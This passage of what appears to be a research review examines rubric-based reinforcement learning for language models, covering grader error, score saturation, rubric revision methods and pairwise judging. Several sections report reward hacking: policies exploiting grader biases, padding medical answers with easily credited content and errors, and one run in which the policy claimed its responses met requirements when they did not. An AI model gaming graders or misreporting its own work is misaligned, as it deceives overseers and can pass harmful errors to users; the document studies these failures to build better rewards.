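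They then tested whether the graders' verdicts depended on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything the criterion asked for and leaving general remarks in place. A grader that checked for the required content should have withdrawn nearly all of the credits, but GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82% of them and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the graders kept 93% and 95%, respectively. These figures don't describe all verdicts, since the sample contained only credited responses, and some of those may not have deserved credit even before the edit.

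Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into graders in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings.

### When judges set the rubric aside

Better grading did not remove the second cause. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the three panel models compare its responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without seeing the rubric (rubric-free judging).

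The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7. The last column shows how the ratings changed when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
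| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The judges' instructions explain part of the reversal. Judges had to rate conciseness separately, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The average response had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. If a response triples in length and the same proportion of its claims is false, it contains three times as many false claims and gets a lower correctness rating.

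The team's own analysis fits this reading. When a later checkpoint met more of the criteria that require particular content, its response to the same prompt tended to contain more claims (correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of false ones (−0.01). The policy may therefore have been about as reliable per claim as before, but a patient reading its answers would still come across more errors.

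No physicians compared the two models' responses, so we don't know whether the judges with the rubric or those without it came closer to expert opinion. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench. Among 718 prompts on which both kinds of judging produced a clear winner, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 68% of the time, and judges without it preferred the starting model 57% of the time. In the research-planning experiment by Goel and colleagues, human experts preferred the rubric-trained model, so rubric training doesn't necessarily make answers worse, but the rubric score alone can't be used to determine whether it has.

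### Rewarding what is present

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which reward a response for containing something, and absence-based ones, which require it to avoid something, such as errors. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

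Experts' rubrics also favor presence-based criteria, though less strongly. On HealthBench, these carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria carry 22.5%, counting penalties by their size. In the tick rubric, 25 of 30 points reward something the response contains. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every false or irrelevant thing a response might add.

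The explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not retrain a policy on rubrics that give more weight to absence-based criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead examines how criterion scores are combined. In a weighted sum, a response can offset one failure with several easy successes, so the study groups criteria into dimensions and requires the criteria within each dimension to be met together.

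Whatever the cause, the policy met only 43% of the weighted rubric criteria after training, up from 29% before. It was a 7-billion-parameter model with far less medical knowledge than a physician. Score and quality can therefore diverge while a model is still well below the level of the experts who wrote the rubric, so a low rubric score doesn't protect against reward hacking.

### Clinical errors that no criterion covers

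Adding penalties helps only with errors that the rubric's author anticipates. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many clinical errors get past existing rubrics. They had another model insert one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into each of OpenAI o3's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. Then they graded the original and altered answers with the benchmark's own rubric.

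The most common result was a tie. Each benchmark's score is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. A perfect rubric would score 1, and random choice would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5. On HealthBench, the rubric favored the original in a majority of pairs for only 3 of 13 types of error.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. They judged the same in every review of a wrong dose or a wrong numerical threshold, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting these two types of error. Response C to the tick question would still score 1.00 if it recommended ten times the right dose of doxycycline, because it would still name the drug.

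Farrow and colleagues' result suggests how errors could spread in training, although they did not train a model. If a longer response earns two more points and adds an error that no criterion covers, the update reinforces the error along with the useful additions.

Checking claims against outside sources can catch some of what rubrics miss. On 380 pairs with tied scores, a system that split each answer into claims and searched for evidence flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, but a reward that penalized every flagged claim would probably punish many true statements.

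### Grader error near the top

The grader's random errors matter more as the real differences between responses shrink. Suppose the grader gets a share *g* of its verdicts wrong at random, and a share *q* of responses truly meet a criterion. The part of the variance in its verdicts that reflects real differences is

$$\frac{(1-2g)^2\,q(1-q)}{v(1-v)},\qquad v=q(1-g)+(1-q)g$$

where *v* is the share of responses that the grader credits.

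| Wrong verdicts | Half of responses meet the criterion | 90% meet it | 98% meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 81% | 48% |
| 5% | 81% | 61% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 39% | 12% |

A grader that is wrong 5% of the time works well enough when half of the responses fail, but once 98% of them pass, its errors account for three quarters of the variation in its verdicts.

Such errors can even hide saturation. Suppose eight responses all deserve full marks on ten criteria, but the grader makes random errors and wrongly fails 1% of the individual criterion checks. About 55% of such groups will then contain unequal scores. The trainer would see advantage collapse in fewer than half the groups and might conclude that the model was still learning from the rubric.

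Fan and Yoon point out that wrongly crediting a single criterion can also reverse an update. Suppose seven responses to the tick question omit only the two-point remark on pregnancy and allergies, and an eighth omits only the four-point warning signs. The seven should score 0.92 and the eighth 0.84, which gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. If the grader wrongly credits the warning signs, the eighth scores 1.00 and its advantage becomes +2.65. The same mistake would do much less harm early in training, when a response that only recommends seeing a clinician would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 and probably still rank last.

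Random errors partly cancel out over many groups, but errors that consistently favor one kind of response don't. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Between steps 400 and 600, the policy earned an average of 98% of the points on these rubrics, which left little apparent room for improvement.

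Every 20 steps, the team also had GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's responses to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In a parallel science experiment, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. GPT-4o-mini withheld deserved credit on at most 3% of criteria, so nearly all its errors gave undeserved credit. Claude graded only the benchmark responses, so the experiment can't show how much of the 98% was deserved.

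*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a run in which all eight responses earned full credit in 41% of groups by step 600. During the run, the policy increasingly wrote that its responses met the requirements, even when the requested explanation was missing. Full credit across a group can therefore mean that the policy has learned to earn credit from the grader without meeting the criteria.

The criteria that still separate strong responses are probably harder to grade than average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader error, cites results for 18 graders on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria, ranged from 56% to 85%; guessing would give 50%. A stronger grader would make fewer errors, but it would also apply wrong criteria more accurately.

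### Two attempts to limit the damage

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, makes credit harder to earn. For each criterion, the grader separately scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content, and is supported by evidence. Only the lowest score counts. The method also revises the criteria and their weights during training, and adds a reward if a small model can answer factual questions using only the response.

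With Qwen3-4B, this raised the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 10.6 under ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, about half of that gain, and freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2. But Dr. GRPO reached 13.3 without any of these additions. Each configuration ran once, so differences this small are uncertain.

Yang and colleagues leave the grader and the criteria alone. At each training step, their method removes a random share *f* of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for every response in a group. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time. If each criterion drops out independently, a response's expected lead over the group average shrinks by the factor 1 − *f*, which GRPO's rescaling undoes, and the lead acquires a variance of

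$$f(1-f)\sum_{k} w_k^2\,d_k^2$$

where *dₖ* is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion *k* and the group's average verdict. Suppose a response leads by 10 points and *f* is 0.5, so its expected lead is 5. If the lead comes from one criterion, its standard deviation is also 5. If it comes from ten criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is only 1.6. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than single tricks, although the researchers present this as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

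Dropping about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best medical score hardly changed (31.5% against 31.2%), so in medicine dropout mainly slowed the decline. Stopping the medical run without dropout at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout, but a trainer needs some outside signal to recognize the peak.

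The team also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's verdicts vary most. It did worse than ordinary training, with a late score of 27.0%, and GPT-4o-mini gave more undeserved credit. This result comes from one medical run, but it is what one would expect if much of the remaining variation is grader error.

Dropout can weaken training when responses score near the maximum, because only one valid criterion may still separate them. Removing half of the criteria at each step removes that criterion in about half of the steps, and in those steps any differences in score on that prompt come only from the grader's errors.

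## Restoring room to improve with harder prompts and revised criteria

When a model earns nearly full scores on its training rubrics, developers can look for harder prompts or change the criteria. Either can restore headroom, meaning quality differences that a rubric can still detect. But the new score differences may come from faulty criteria or grader errors, and specialists may not have written the new criteria.

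### Choosing prompts the policy still fails

Prompt selection takes the least work. The trainer samples several responses to each prompt, grades them, and keeps the prompts on which responses fail some criteria or differ in score. OpenAI used similar reasoning to select difficult conversations for HealthBench Professional.

Keeping only the prompts where the policy still fails a criterion also selects for faulty rubrics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts have a wrong or overly narrow criterion that good responses fail, and the policy fails a criterion on 5% of the other 900. Of the 145 prompts kept, 100 (69%) have a faulty rubric, compared with 10% before selection.

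Keeping only prompts on which rewards differ removes some faulty criteria. If all eight responses to the tick question fail the same false criterion and meet all the others, they get the same reward, and the trainer drops the prompt. But a narrow criterion often remains, because some responses name doxycycline and others name amoxicillin, so their rewards differ.

The filter also keeps prompts on which scores differ only because of grader errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are saturated, but random errors produce unequal scores on 55% of them, as in the earlier example of a grader that wrongly fails 1% of checks. About 495 of these prompts will pass the filter, along with the 100 on which responses really differ. Grading each response twice and counting only failures that occur both times would remove nearly all of the random errors, but not consistent ones.

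Specialists should therefore check the selected rubrics before training continues. In the first example, selection would leave them 145 rubrics to read instead of 1,000.

Training on easier prompts can also improve answers to harder ones. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models with physicians' criteria on 4,000 HealthBench prompts of standard difficulty and tested them on 1,000 hard ones. The average share of available points rose from 23.8% to 27.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 34.3% to 38.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both models still missed most of the points, so the result provides little evidence about models that already score near the maximum on the easier prompts.

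### Replacing only the saturated criteria

RARE, the method of Tian and colleagues, keeps the same prompts and revises the criteria during training. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, a task in which one request can have many good answers. GPT-5.4 wrote a starting rubric of three to eight criteria for each request, and Qwen3.7-Plus graded the scripts. Each criterion had several score levels instead of pass or fail.

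Whenever a request comes up in training, the method takes these steps:

1. The policy writes eight scripts, and the grader scores them on every criterion.
2. The algorithm finds the criteria on which all eight scripts earned the maximum.
3. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and replaces up to three of these criteria with new ones, which test differences that the rest of the rubric misses. Each replacement keeps the old criterion's maximum score.
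4. The grader scores the same eight scripts on the replacements.
5. GRPO updates the policy using the new rewards, and the revised rubric stays in use for the next visit to that request.

The reward combines the new scores with the ones that did not change:

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in U}s'_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin U}s_{ij}}{\sum_{j}M_j}$$

Here *U* is the set of replaced criteria, *s′* is a score on a replacement, *s* is a score on a retained criterion, and *Mⱼ* is the maximum score for criterion *j*.

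Suppose all eight responses to the tick question score 1.00. The method might replace the four-point criterion on warning signs with one that gives 4 points if every listed sign comes with advice on how quickly to act, 2 points if only some do, and 0 if none do. If two responses earn 4 points, three earn 2 and three earn 0, the rewards become 1.00, 0.92 and 0.84. The advantages, which were all zero, become +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12.

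In one of the study's examples, eight ghost stories all earned full marks for including the requested elements. The replacement criterion gave points for an ending that explained the earlier events. A script that revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure got no points, because that ending left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues graded the trained policies on 596 new requests using twelve fixed measures of script quality. They averaged the results over four training runs:

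| Training | Score (0–100) | Gain over fixed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | – |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 | – |
| RARE, replacements name desired qualities | 74.0 | +1.98 |
| RARE, replacements of both kinds | 74.6 | +2.65 |
| RARE, replacements name observed flaws | 75.8 | +3.82 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also graded the final scripts, so part of the gain could reflect its own biases. But human readers also preferred the scripts from the best version. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority favored RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubrics in 13. Counting each of the remaining nine as half a win gives RARE a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. The students were not screenwriters, so this is evidence about readers' preferences, not professional standards.

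A criterion can become saturated before the policy has mastered it. If a policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, all eight responses will meet it in 66% of groups. Tian and colleagues took 940 cases in which RARE had replaced criteria and had the final policy write eight new scripts for each. On the old criteria, 90.4% of scripts earned full marks, but all eight did so in only 66.3% of cases. In the other third, the discarded criteria would again have distinguished between scripts or revealed a fault they all shared. If RARE had replaced the criterion on warning signs of Lyme disease, the policy could have started leaving them out without losing reward.

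RARE never replaces a criterion that every response fails, because the policy may still have to learn what it requires. This rule keeps difficult criteria, such as the one about the falling blood marker that three frontier models missed, but it also keeps wrong criteria that accurate responses consistently fail. The wrong criteria stay in the rubric as RARE replaces valid ones, and they will reward any later response that makes the mistake they contain.

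### Why naming flaws worked better

Replacement criteria that named flaws scored 1.84 points higher than those that named desired qualities, under the same rules for when to replace a criterion. A response gets full marks on a flaw criterion if the flaw is absent, and fewer marks the worse the flaw is.

One likely reason is that GPT-5.4 had just observed the flaw in the current scripts, so the scripts usually differed on it. Flaw criteria gave the eight scripts different scores in 78.2% of replacement events, compared with 67.5% for criteria about desired qualities. Flaw criteria also lasted longer. Among criteria that initially left room to improve and came up unchanged in the second pass through the data, 24.5% of flaw criteria had become saturated, compared with 34.1% of the others.

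Flaw criteria also don't prescribe a particular fix. A writer can address "the ending leaves earlier events unexplained" with any plot that works, while "the ending reveals who sent the letters" requires a specific one. Similarly, a criterion can penalize useless antibiotics without requiring doxycycline.

The comparison also comes close to testing the Scale AI team's suspicion about presence-based criteria. Its results favor criteria about what a response should avoid, at least for scripts. These criteria still need to be combined with others, because a nearly empty answer has few flaws to penalize.

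### Criteria that change with the policy's answers

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing criteria to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt from search results, and this rubric stayed in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read the model's new responses and the sources it had found, then added criteria.

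Some of the added criteria rewarded relevant knowledge that only certain responses contained. Others penalized bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. After each step, the method deleted the added criteria on which all responses scored the same and kept a limited number of those on which scores varied most.

The changing criteria raised the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the initial rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training continued. A separate comparison of fixed rubrics suggests that information from outside the model matters a lot. After 500 steps, the average on four benchmarks was 56.7 with rubrics based on search results and 55.6 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory.

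The method also worked without a stronger model to write the criteria and grade against them. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from, in both roles. The average score rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models filled those roles. These gains come from rubric training as a whole, so they don't show how much the changing criteria contributed when Qwen3-8B wrote them. The policy had also already learned from a stronger model, since it was trained to imitate 16,000 examples from GPT-5 before the rubric training began.

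When Tian and colleagues adapted this method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, below the 72.0 from fixed rubrics. Scripts don't depend on search results, so the adapted version lacked one of the original's main advantages. Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores may also favor criteria that the grader marks inconsistently.

*EvoRubrics* trains the rubric writer together with the policy. Both use the same base model, with a small separate set of trainable weights for each role. At every step, the policy generates several responses, the rubric writer generates several rubrics, and a grader applies every rubric to every response. The policy's reward for each response is the response's average score across the rubrics. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts: how much a rubric's scores vary, how different its criteria are from each other, how closely it resembles the physicians'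 rubric, and how much it helps the policy improve its answers through revision, as measured by the physicians' rubric.

Ding and colleagues compared this with training on the physicians' fixed rubrics, using the hard HealthBench prompts as the test. They also trained a version without any physician-written criteria:

| Training criteria | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 38.3% |
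| Changing rubrics, guided by the physicians' | 36.6% | 42.3% |
| Changing rubrics, no physician-written criteria | 34.0% | not tested |

Training directly on physicians' criteria surprisingly did worse, even though physicians' criteria also determined the test scores. This result comes from only one run of each configuration. Restored room to improve can't be the main explanation, because these policies were far from meeting all the criteria. Averaging each response's score over several rubrics may have made the reward less noisy. A rubric writer no stronger than the policy may also have written criteria that the policy could meet some of the time, which GRPO requires.

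Guidance from the physicians' rubrics mattered more on a second medical benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.0% on it before any of this training, 60.5% after training with guided rubrics, and 41.7% after training without physician-written criteria. Apparently, a rubric writer rewarded mainly for finding differences can learn to pick out differences that matter little elsewhere.

### Refining criteria before training

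Criteria can also be written for better answers before the policy produces any. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that rewards need to be accurate mainly for the best responses, because the ideal policy under a drift penalty weights responses exponentially by reward.

Suppose the reward equals a response's rank among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that it may misrank the top 10%. The table shows the average true percentile rank after training with a moderate penalty (*β* = 0.1) and a weak one (*β* = 0.01).

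| Reward's treatment of the top 10% | Moderate penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks them correctly | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Gives them all the same score | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| Ranks them in reverse | 89.0 | 91.0 |

The errors hardly matter with a moderate penalty, but with a weak one, nearly all of the trained policy's responses come from the top 10%, so the result depends on how the reward ranks them. Reversing the ranking of the bottom 10% instead would make almost no difference in either case.

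To score the best responses more accurately, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 draft a rubric from the prompt, compare two responses that scored well on it, and add or revise criteria to separate them. They then repeated the comparison and revision with the two responses that scored highest on the revised rubric. In one medical example, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them mentioned.

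The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the finished rubrics and tested it on HealthBench and the finance part of PRBench:

| Responses used to refine the rubrics | HealthBench | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 29.1% | 26.9% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 35.1% | 30.2% |

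The quality and variety of the compared responses both clearly mattered. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the best refined rubrics delayed this decline.

Even the refined rubrics often failed to identify the preferred response when both were good. On pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, which was stronger than the starting policy, the unrefined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's overall preference 40.3% of the time and the refined ones at most 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so rates below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the preferences, so agreement with specialists could be lower.

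### Scoring by difficulty and discrimination

Rubric Response Theory leaves the criteria as they are and changes how the reward combines them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model that test designers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. The probability that response *i* meets criterion *j* is

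$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

Here *zᵢ* is the quality of the response. The difficulty of the criterion, *bⱼ*, is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting it. The discrimination, *aⱼ*, measures how sharply that chance rises with quality, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the method updates the network as new verdicts arrive. The method then estimates each response's quality as the value that best explains all its verdicts, assuming extreme values are rare. This estimate replaces the weighted share of criteria met as the reward.

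Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution, and two criteria are equally difficult (*b* = 0) but have discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A response that meets only the more discriminating criterion gets an estimated quality of +0.36, and a response that meets only the other gets −0.36. An ordinary rubric with equal weights would give both responses the same score.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the grader, this raised the average share of criteria met on four datasets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. On the medical and science datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points for criteria the starting model often failed. The responses were also shorter, which makes it less likely that they met more criteria just by including more. But each configuration was run only once, and with two other base models the overall differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, so the advantage may depend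 on the model.

The method ignores the weights the rubric's author chose. If nearly every response identifies Lyme disease (eight points) but only some mention pregnancy and allergies (two points), the second criterion could influence the reward more than the first. Even so, the weighted score also rose by 1.7 points in the Qwen3.5-4B experiment.

The model assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion, but they meet a wrong criterion less often. Since the method allows only positive discrimination, it can reduce such a criterion's influence but can't turn the reward into a penalty. It also can't create room to improve when responses all meet every criterion, because they get the same estimated quality.

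### Who supplies the new standard

Rubric Response Theory relies on the criteria already in the rubric. In the other methods, a model writes new ones, with help that the policy doesn't have when it answers:

| Method | Writer of the new criteria | What helps the writer |
|---|---|---|
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | Greater ability than the policy, and eight responses to compare |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-8B | Search results, and several responses to compare |
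| EvoRubrics | The policy's own base model, with separate training | Physicians' rubrics, in the main version |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1 | Responses from stronger models |

RARE's room to improve therefore comes from GPT-5.4, which has far more knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its result shows that a strong model can keep finding faults in a weak one's work. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to do this. *DR Tulu* and *EvoRubrics* are more encouraging for that developer because their rubric writers could be as weak as the policy's base model. But those policies were also weak, and both teams had first trained them on answers from a stronger model.

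Revision can also gradually replace the criteria that experts wrote. RARE visits each prompt twice and can replace three criteria each time, so a six-criterion rubric could end up with none of its original criteria. Even if specialists had written and checked the original rubric, the final one would then consist entirely of criteria that no specialist had approved.

None of these studies had specialists revise the criteria during training. Shao and colleagues note that experts often refine rubrics repeatedly, but they are referring to benchmark authors preparing rubrics for use. Reading the policy's latest answers could help specialists notice requirements they had missed, as happened with the programmers who changed their criteria while grading.

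Time would be the main obstacle to having specialists revise rubrics during training. RARE revised rubrics 3,336 times across three training runs, one for each type of video. The runs took about 205 hours in total. At 15 minutes per revision, specialists would need 834 hours, and training would have to pause while they worked.

A slower version of RARE would suit specialists better. It uses one rubric for all requests of the same type and revises it only five times per run, based on responses to at least 12 different requests. It scored 1.08 points above a fixed shared rubric. Specialists could easily make 15 revisions in total, but a shared rubric can't contain the particular facts that make per-prompt rubrics useful in medicine. For per-prompt rubrics, specialists could revise a batch of saturated ones between training rounds.

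### Comparing scores after the rubric changes

Scores from before and after a rubric change can't be compared. In the tick example, the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.91 when the criterion on warning signs changed, although the responses stayed the same. A trainer who saw only the average might conclude that the policy had become worse.

Replacing criteria doesn't disturb the GRPO update, because RARE scores all eight responses on the replacements before it calculates advantages. But it makes training harder to monitor, because a change in reward could come from a change in the quality of the answers or in the strictness of the criteria.

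Trainers therefore need a measure that doesn't change. Tian and colleagues used their twelve fixed measures and also retested new scripts on the replaced criteria. With expert rubrics, a trainer could keep some of the specialists' criteria out of the reward and grade every checkpoint on them. Once these criteria also became saturated, as they eventually would, the trainer could still use them to detect whether the policy had lost an ability, but not whether it was still improving.

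Grading saved responses from an earlier checkpoint on the newest rubric favors the newer policy, because the rubric writer added criteria to expose flaws in the earlier responses and the newer policy was trained to avoid those flaws. A fair comparison needs criteria from someone who has seen neither policy's answers.

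## Comparing responses that all pass

Revised criteria separate tied responses by stating a new requirement. In pairwise grading, a judge instead reads two responses side by side and chooses the better one. Like an examiner's global rating, the choice can reflect anything the judge notices, so nobody has to specify the deciding factor in advance.

For example, three responses to the tick question each meet all five positive criteria and score 1.00. Response F also explains how to take the antibiotic and when the rash should fade. Response G adds nothing beyond the criteria. Response H puts the advice to see a clinician at the end of a long history of Lyme disease. Most readers would probably prefer F to G and G to H, but the equal rubric scores give GRPO no signal to favor one over another.

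### From wins to scores

GRPO needs a number for each response, and comparisons only supply wins and losses. The usual way to convert them is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength *s*, and the probability that response *i* beats response *j* is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}},\qquad \theta_i=\ln s_i$$

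A response twice as strong as another should therefore win two comparisons out of three. Suppose a judge compares each pair of the tick responses 15 times:

| Pair | Result | Probability if the strengths are F = 4, G = 2, H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F against G | 10–5 | 4/6 = 67% |
| G against H | 10–5 | 2/3 = 67% |
| F against H | 12–3 | 4/5 = 80% |

These strengths fit the results exactly. Real results are messier, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed wins most likely. The logarithms of the strengths, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, can then serve as rewards, and GRPO converts them into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

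The judge doesn't have to compare every pair. F's odds against G are 2 to 1, and so are G's against H, so the model would predict odds of 4 to 1 for F against H even without a direct comparison. But the model can't represent circular preferences. If F beat G, G beat H and H beat F, each by 10 to 5, all three would get the same strength and GRPO would again have no signal.

Comparing every pair of responses also takes many judgments. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, which take 56 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset a preference for whichever response comes first.

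### What correct solutions reveal about a model

In October 2026, researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions published *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which tests how much information remains in answers that are all correct. For both late 2025 and early 2026, they tried to predict the ability of eight new models from seven or eight models released in the previous half-year.

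A benchmark question counted as saturated if the three strongest older models had all solved it. One of those three served as the judge. It was shown only correct solutions to saturated questions, two at a time, and chose which one it thought came from the more capable model. The researchers measured the new models' actual ability on the remaining, harder questions.

To convert wins into ability, they first had the judge compare older models with each other. This showed how much the log odds of winning rise with each unit of ability, a number they call *k*. If a new model wins *w* of *n* comparisons with an older model of ability *θᵣ*, its estimated ability is

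$$\hat\theta=\theta_r+\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{w+1}{n-w+1}$$

Adding one to both the wins and the losses keeps the estimate finite when a model wins every comparison. With *k* = 0.8, a new model that wins 15 of 20 comparisons with an older model of ability 1.0 has an estimated ability of 1.0 + 0.98/0.8 = 2.2. The researchers combined such estimates across benchmarks and older models.

Scores on the saturated questions can't tell the new models apart, so the baseline prediction for each was the older models' average ability.

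| Prediction based on | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Older models' average ability | 1.37 |
| A judge rating one solution at a time | 1.01 |
| Embeddings (numerical representations of the text) | 1.01 |
| Countable features, such as length | 0.86 |
| A judge comparing two solutions | 0.26 |

Comparison reduced the error to about a fifth of the baseline's. It was the only method with a statistically significant advantage over the baseline across all four subjects together. The judges were no stronger than the previous half-year's best models, yet their errors did not grow as the new models surpassed the older ones. This is encouraging for using weaker judges to supervise stronger policies.

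The advantage shrank when more models had to solve a question before it counted as saturated. The next table shows the error of pairwise judging divided by the error of the baseline, which predicts the average. Values above 1 mean pairwise judging did worse than the baseline.

| Models that must solve the question | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
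| Three strongest older models | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Six strongest older models | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| All older and new models | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Stricter definitions take out the questions on which strong and weak solutions are easiest to tell apart and move them into the set used to measure ability, which changes what the judge has to predict. Comparisons remained most reliable in coding and cybersecurity, where a solution records many steps and tool calls, while science solutions are often short.

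The last row is closest to rubric training at saturation, where every response passes. A reply to a patient probably resembles a science answer more than a long coding session, but the science result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 2.41. The judge's task is also harder in GRPO than in this study. The study pooled comparisons of different models on up to 100 questions, while a judge in GRPO has to rank eight responses by one model to one prompt.

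### Turning observed differences into criteria

Comparing responses can also supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and tie, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Turning that difference into a criterion breaks the tie.

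At every training step, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and converts the useful ones into weighted criteria. It must base each criterion on something in the responses and may not add requirements from its own knowledge. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric, and GRPO uses the combined score.

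Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far a rubric can mislead an update:

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i\in M}|w_i|$$

Here *g_U* is the update that true quality would produce, *g_R* is the update from the rubric, and *M* is the set of missing criteria. The square root depends on the policy, not the rubric, so adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is valid, so it doesn't apply if o3-mini adds an invalid one.

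The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of human-written rubrics, one written by experts for 1,864 science and mathematics prompts and the other for 1,500 general prompts. The first two results in the table come from training on the expert set and the last two from training on the general set. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed competitor's.

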